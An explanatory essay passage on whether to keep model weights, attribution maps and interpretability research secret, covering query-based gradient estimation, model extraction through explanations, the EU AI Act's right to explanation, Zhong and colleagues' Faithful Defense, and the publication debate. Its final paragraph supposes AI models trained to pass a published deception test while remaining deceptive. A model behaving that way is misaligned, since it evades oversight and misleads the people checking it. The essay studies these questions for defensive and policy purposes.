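| The weights | Exact maps, outside audits and proofs about the network | Exact gradients, with no need to extract a copy | Yes, until someone leaks or extracts them |
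| The explanation of one prediction | The person affected can check the decision and contest it | Clues about the weights or the data that the label doesn't give | Yes, query by query, unless the law requires an explanation |

It is too late to keep existing methods secret. Saliency maps have been public since 2013, and anyone can download code for Grad-CAM. Publication has also helped defenders. Adebayo and colleagues could show that Guided Backpropagation hardly depends on a network's weights because its backward rule was public. Athalye and Carlini could break the pixel deflection defence because Prakash and colleagues had described it. If it had stayed private, its users might have kept trusting it.

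Publishing weights is a harder choice because defenders have conflicting needs. An owner who hides extra noise in low-attribution pixels wants the weights kept secret. Someone removing private details from a photograph before sending it to a service would benefit from having the service's weights. Cloak can learn its mask on substitute networks, but that mask may not suit the real one. Auditors looking for a backdoor also need the weights, as do researchers who want to prove that a set of pixels cannot change the label.

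Explanations of single predictions are the easiest to control, since a service can decide separately for each user and image whether to show one. But users and attackers are hard to tell apart. Nadeem and colleagues point out that both interact with explanations in similar ways but with opposite aims. They also criticise security papers that offer explanations to a system's users and designers without considering that adversaries will see them too. A company can show maps only to its own malware analysts, but the users of a public website may include attackers.

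Releasing explanations can also harm people other than the owner. In *SoK: Taming the Triangle* (2023), Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues review evidence that explanations reveal more about whether someone was in the training data if that person is an outlier or belongs to a minority group to which the model generalises poorly. A service provider that considers only the average risk could miss the higher risk to these people.

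### The owner's advantage and when it disappears

The owner of a private network can compute an exact gradient map in one backward pass. An outsider who sees class scores can only estimate the gradient, by changing one colour value at a time:

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{S_c(x+\delta e_i) - S_c(x)}{\delta}$$

Here e_i is an image with a 1 at position i and zeros elsewhere, and δ is a small number. For a 224 by 224 colour photograph, this takes 150,529 queries, or about $150 at a price of $1 per thousand. If the outsider masks one block of 16 by 16 pixels at a time instead, it takes 197 queries, or about 20 cents, to get a map as coarse as Grad-CAM's. If the service returns only labels, masking one block will rarely change the answer, and most of the map will be blank.

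The alternative is to train a substitute network on the service's answers and compute maps on that. The substitute may give the same answers but rely on different pixels. Suppose two neighbouring pixels x₁ and x₂ are equally bright in every ordinary photograph, and the owner's network computes S = 2x₁. A substitute trained on ordinary photographs could learn S = 2x₂, which fits the data perfectly. The owner's gradient map is (2, 0), and the substitute's is (0, 2). An attacker who trusted the substitute would change x₂, which has no effect on the owner's network.

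But this advantage is fragile, because the attacker could query an unnatural image with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, get a score of 2, and see that the substitute is wrong. A single gradient map from the service would also reveal the error.

In real networks, the owner's advantage depends on how precise the attacker's knowledge has to be. The few pixels that were enough for one of Carter and colleagues' networks were usually not enough for another, so an attacker who needed those exact pixels would learn little from a substitute network. But the attacker often doesn't need an accurate map, because adversarial examples can transfer between networks whose maps differ. An attacker who can query the service can also try several images and keep one that works, whereas the defender has to choose suitable pixels for every image.

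The owner's advantage therefore helps most when the weights are private and the service returns little information and limits queries. It disappears if the owner publishes the weights, because anyone can compute the same maps. It shrinks if the owner builds on a public network and keeps only the last layer private, as in the models that Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues copied. It also shrinks gradually if the service returns detailed maps and someone collects enough of them.

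Cryptographers usually assume that the attacker knows the method and lacks only the key. A network's weights make a poor key, because every answer depends on them and replacing them means training a new network. Keeping the weights private can still help their owner, but a defence that fails once they leak needs to be backed up by one that doesn't depend on secrecy, such as adversarial training or randomised smoothing. RobustBench already tests its networks against attackers who know the weights.

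### Duties to explain

An owner may have a legal duty to provide explanations. Article 86 of the EU AI Act, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases certain decisions about them on a high-risk AI system. The system must be listed in the Act's Annex III, with an exception for one category, and the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III covers uses in employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, among others (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026).

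Article 86(1) requires the organisation to explain the AI system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". It does not mention weights or attribution maps, so the organisation has some choice about what to reveal. A Grad-CAM map alone would probably be a poor explanation, because it might show that a face recognition system relied on the area around the eyes, but not why that area led to a match.

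The duty falls on the organisation that uses the system, which may have bought it without getting access to the weights. In that case, it would have to ask the supplier for gradient maps or make its own saliency maps by altering the image piece by piece.

It isn't entirely clear when people can start relying on this right. The EU AI Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, according to its Article 113, *Entry into Force and Application*. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which doesn't appear to have been postponed. But in July 2026 the European Union postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, because standards and national authorities were not ready. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027. The right covers only high-risk systems, so it may have little practical effect before then, although a court could take a different view.

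The postponement runs until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which Annex I covers. A program that reads X-rays would usually fall under these rules as a medical device. The right in Article 86 would not apply on that basis, because it covers only Annex III systems.

The 2026 amendments leave the EU's General Data Protection Regulation in force, and Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, interpret it as already requiring explanations for high-stakes decisions. They also cite the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which entitles people to an explanation when a lender refuses them credit. They argue that such an explanation has to reflect the model's real reasoning, whereas attribution scores show which inputs might matter but not how the model combines them. But an attacker can also use an accurate explanation to learn how the model treats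 everyone the explanation applies to.

### Giving a true reason while hiding the model

Zhong and colleagues designed Faithful Defense to resolve this conflict for decision sets, which are models made of explicit rules that each combine one or more conditions. A lender using such a model refuses any applicant who meets all the conditions of at least one rule. The lender could explain a refusal by quoting that rule, such as "income below $5,000", but this would reveal that it refuses everyone with such an income.

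Faithful Defense instead adds other conditions that the applicant happens to meet. A 19-year-old might be told "income below $5,000 and age 20 or under". This is true of the model, since everyone who meets both conditions is refused, but it describes a smaller group. The method chooses the additions that make the group as small as possible:

$$\min_{E \subseteq C_q} \; \mathrm{supp}(R \cup E) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |E| \le l$$

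R is the rule that led to the refusal, C_q is the set of other conditions the applicant meets, and E is the set of conditions the method adds, up to l of them. The support, supp, is the number of people in the lender's data who meet all the conditions in the explanation.

Suppose 200 of the lender's 1,000 past applicants earned less than $5,000. Of these, 50 were aged 20 or under, 80 rented and 100 had no savings. For a 19-year-old tenant without savings, a simple version of the method first adds the age condition, because it leaves the fewest people. If 20 of the remaining 50 rented and 12 had no savings, it adds the savings condition next. The explanation now covers 12 people instead of 200. Choosing conditions one at a time is fast and excludes at least 63% as many people as the best choice would. A slower version uses an optimisation program to find the best choice.

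The method also has the lender repeat an earlier explanation whenever it fits a new applicant, so the attacker learns nothing new about the rules.

Zhong and colleagues tested this on three credit datasets, allowing the attacker up to 2,000 queries. In the most aggressive attack, the attacker took one of the features that appeared most often in past explanations and moved its value just past the stated limit, such as raising an income from $5,000 to $5,001. The attacker then trained a copy of the model on the answers and also used the explanations directly as rules. The researchers compared their method with quoting the original rule, adding random conditions, giving no explanation, and using LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple approximate model around it.

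On all three datasets, the explanations from Faithful Defense covered fewer of the refused applicants in the test data than the original rules or the randomly extended ones did. On two datasets, the attacker's copies also usually made more errors, and were sometimes no better than copies trained without explanations. The difference in errors was less clear on the third dataset. The fast version usually took less than 0.1 seconds per explanation.

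LIME sometimes protected the model slightly better than Faithful Defense after about 1,000 queries, partly because LIME's explanations were wrong. When Zhong and colleagues used them as rules on one dataset, the rules wrongly covered 19.78% of the people the model would not have refused. Faithful Defense made no such errors on any dataset. Accurate explanations help attackers as well as applicants.

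The main weakness is that a true explanation can still mislead the applicant. Someone who is told "income below $5,000, age 20 or under and no savings" may start saving or wait until they turn 21, but the lender will still refuse them because only income matters. Zhong and colleagues defend the added conditions by pointing out that the lender could have split the income rule into one for applicants of 20 or under and one for older applicants without changing any decision. That is correct, but it does not help an applicant who wants to know what to change. They also list helping people improve their situation as a benefit of their explanations, and the added conditions make this harder. Under Article 86, someone could object that an irrelevant condition is not one of the "main elements" of the decision. Mentioning age when it played no part could also suggest discrimination that did not occur.

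Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that no method can protect a model from an attacker with enough queries. Their method also needs explicit rules, which a CNN doesn't have. The closest equivalent for images is a verified explanation like those from VeriX. A service could add unnecessary pixels to the set that must stay fixed without invalidating the proof. This would hide which pixels matter and mislead users, much as Zhong and colleagues' method does. The computation required would also limit this approach to small images.

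Giving people different levels of access would avoid some of this. The applicant could receive the condition that mattered to the decision, and an independent auditor could examine the whole model under a duty of confidentiality. Ferry and colleagues note that a model's owner can manipulate explanations to hide unfair decisions, so someone other than the owner has to check them. An auditor with the weights can recompute a map instead of trusting the one the owner supplies. The applicant's explanation would still reveal something about the model, but an ordinary applicant needs only one explanation, and a lender can look for accounts that request hundreds.

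### Whether to publish interpretability research

The debate about secrecy extends to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out which computations inside a network produce its behaviour. The main worry here is that understanding networks better will help developers build more powerful AI before anyone knows how to make it safe. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023) sets out the arguments and collects the views of several researchers.

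They describe three ways in which the research could speed up AI progress. It might directly produce a better design, inspire someone else's, or help developers find out more quickly why a model performs badly. They knew of no case where it had directly produced a better design. They did find two papers on improving models that had drawn inspiration from it, and the papers' authors confirmed that Anthropic's work on induction heads had been a core motivation. An induction head is a part of a language model that continues repeated patterns, so that after "A B ... A" it predicts "B". H3, a new language model design, was one source of concern at the time. In a comment on *Interpretability externalities case study*, Chan recalled that H3 had helped prompt the 2023 post, but he did not think it should change people's views much.

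The best argument for secrecy concerns future interpretability research rather than these early cases. Lucius Bushnaq, one of the researchers consulted, argued that interpretability had done little for AI capabilities because it was still very poor. He thought that making AI safe would require understanding a language model well enough to write an equally good one by hand, and that anyone who could do that could probably build much stronger systems. If so, the research becomes dangerous at about the same time as it becomes useful. A commenter made a similar argument, comparing interpretability to nuclear physics, where the same discoveries led to reactors and bombs. Researchers would need to agree on confidentiality rules in advance, because they cannot take back a published discovery. Nate Soares favoured a large community that shares its results internally and keeps them from everyone else.

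Far fewer people work on interpretability than on AI capabilities. Supporters of openness argue that publication could therefore speed up interpretability much more, by attracting new researchers and letting them build on each other's work. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, warned that worrying about every indirect effect would paralyse a field that was not yet good at its task. He wanted researchers to think harder about which projects to start, since a project too harmful to publish is probably not worth doing. A commenter argued that interpretability tools, like other software, improve when thousands of people use them and report faults. The commenter would accept AI capabilities arriving six months sooner if everyone could then inspect their own models easily.

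Attribution maps support this last argument. Researchers found the faults in Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM only after many people had used these methods, and a small closed group might have relied on them for longer. The maps are weaker evidence about Bushnaq's concern, because they describe single predictions and reveal little about how to design a better network.

Hobbhahn and Chan recommend deciding case by case. Researchers would publish low-risk work widely, but would show work that might greatly advance capabilities to a few trusted people first. They warn that five harmless papers do not show that the sixth will be harmless, because a few discoveries have most of the impact. This policy requires researchers to predict a discovery's uses before anyone has explored them, and Bushnaq's argument implies that they will often get this wrong.

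Leading researchers have continued to publish. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) is a research agenda written by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and several universities. Bushnaq and Nanda both co-wrote it despite their disagreement. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued publicly for the field in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). His reasons include decisions that the law requires to be explainable, and AI predictions in biology that people cannot yet understand.

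*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* offers more evidence that understanding models leads to better ones. It credits the study of attention mechanisms with numerous fundamental improvements, and urges researchers to look for methods that lead clearly from analysis to improvement. This supports the factual claim behind the case for secrecy, but the essay treats such improvements as a reason to do more interpretability research. Whether the improvements are welcome depends on whether safety improves as quickly as capabilities do.

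Hobbhahn and Chan give a separate reason to withhold some work, similar to the problem of adaptive attackers. If researchers publish a test for deception in AI models, developers might train their models to pass it, and the models could remain deceptive in ways the test doesn't cover. Hobbhahn and Chan therefore suggest keeping some tests in reserve. Withholding tests is easier to justify than hiding a whole method, because other researchers can still examine the method for faults, and the testers can write new test cases if the old ones leak.
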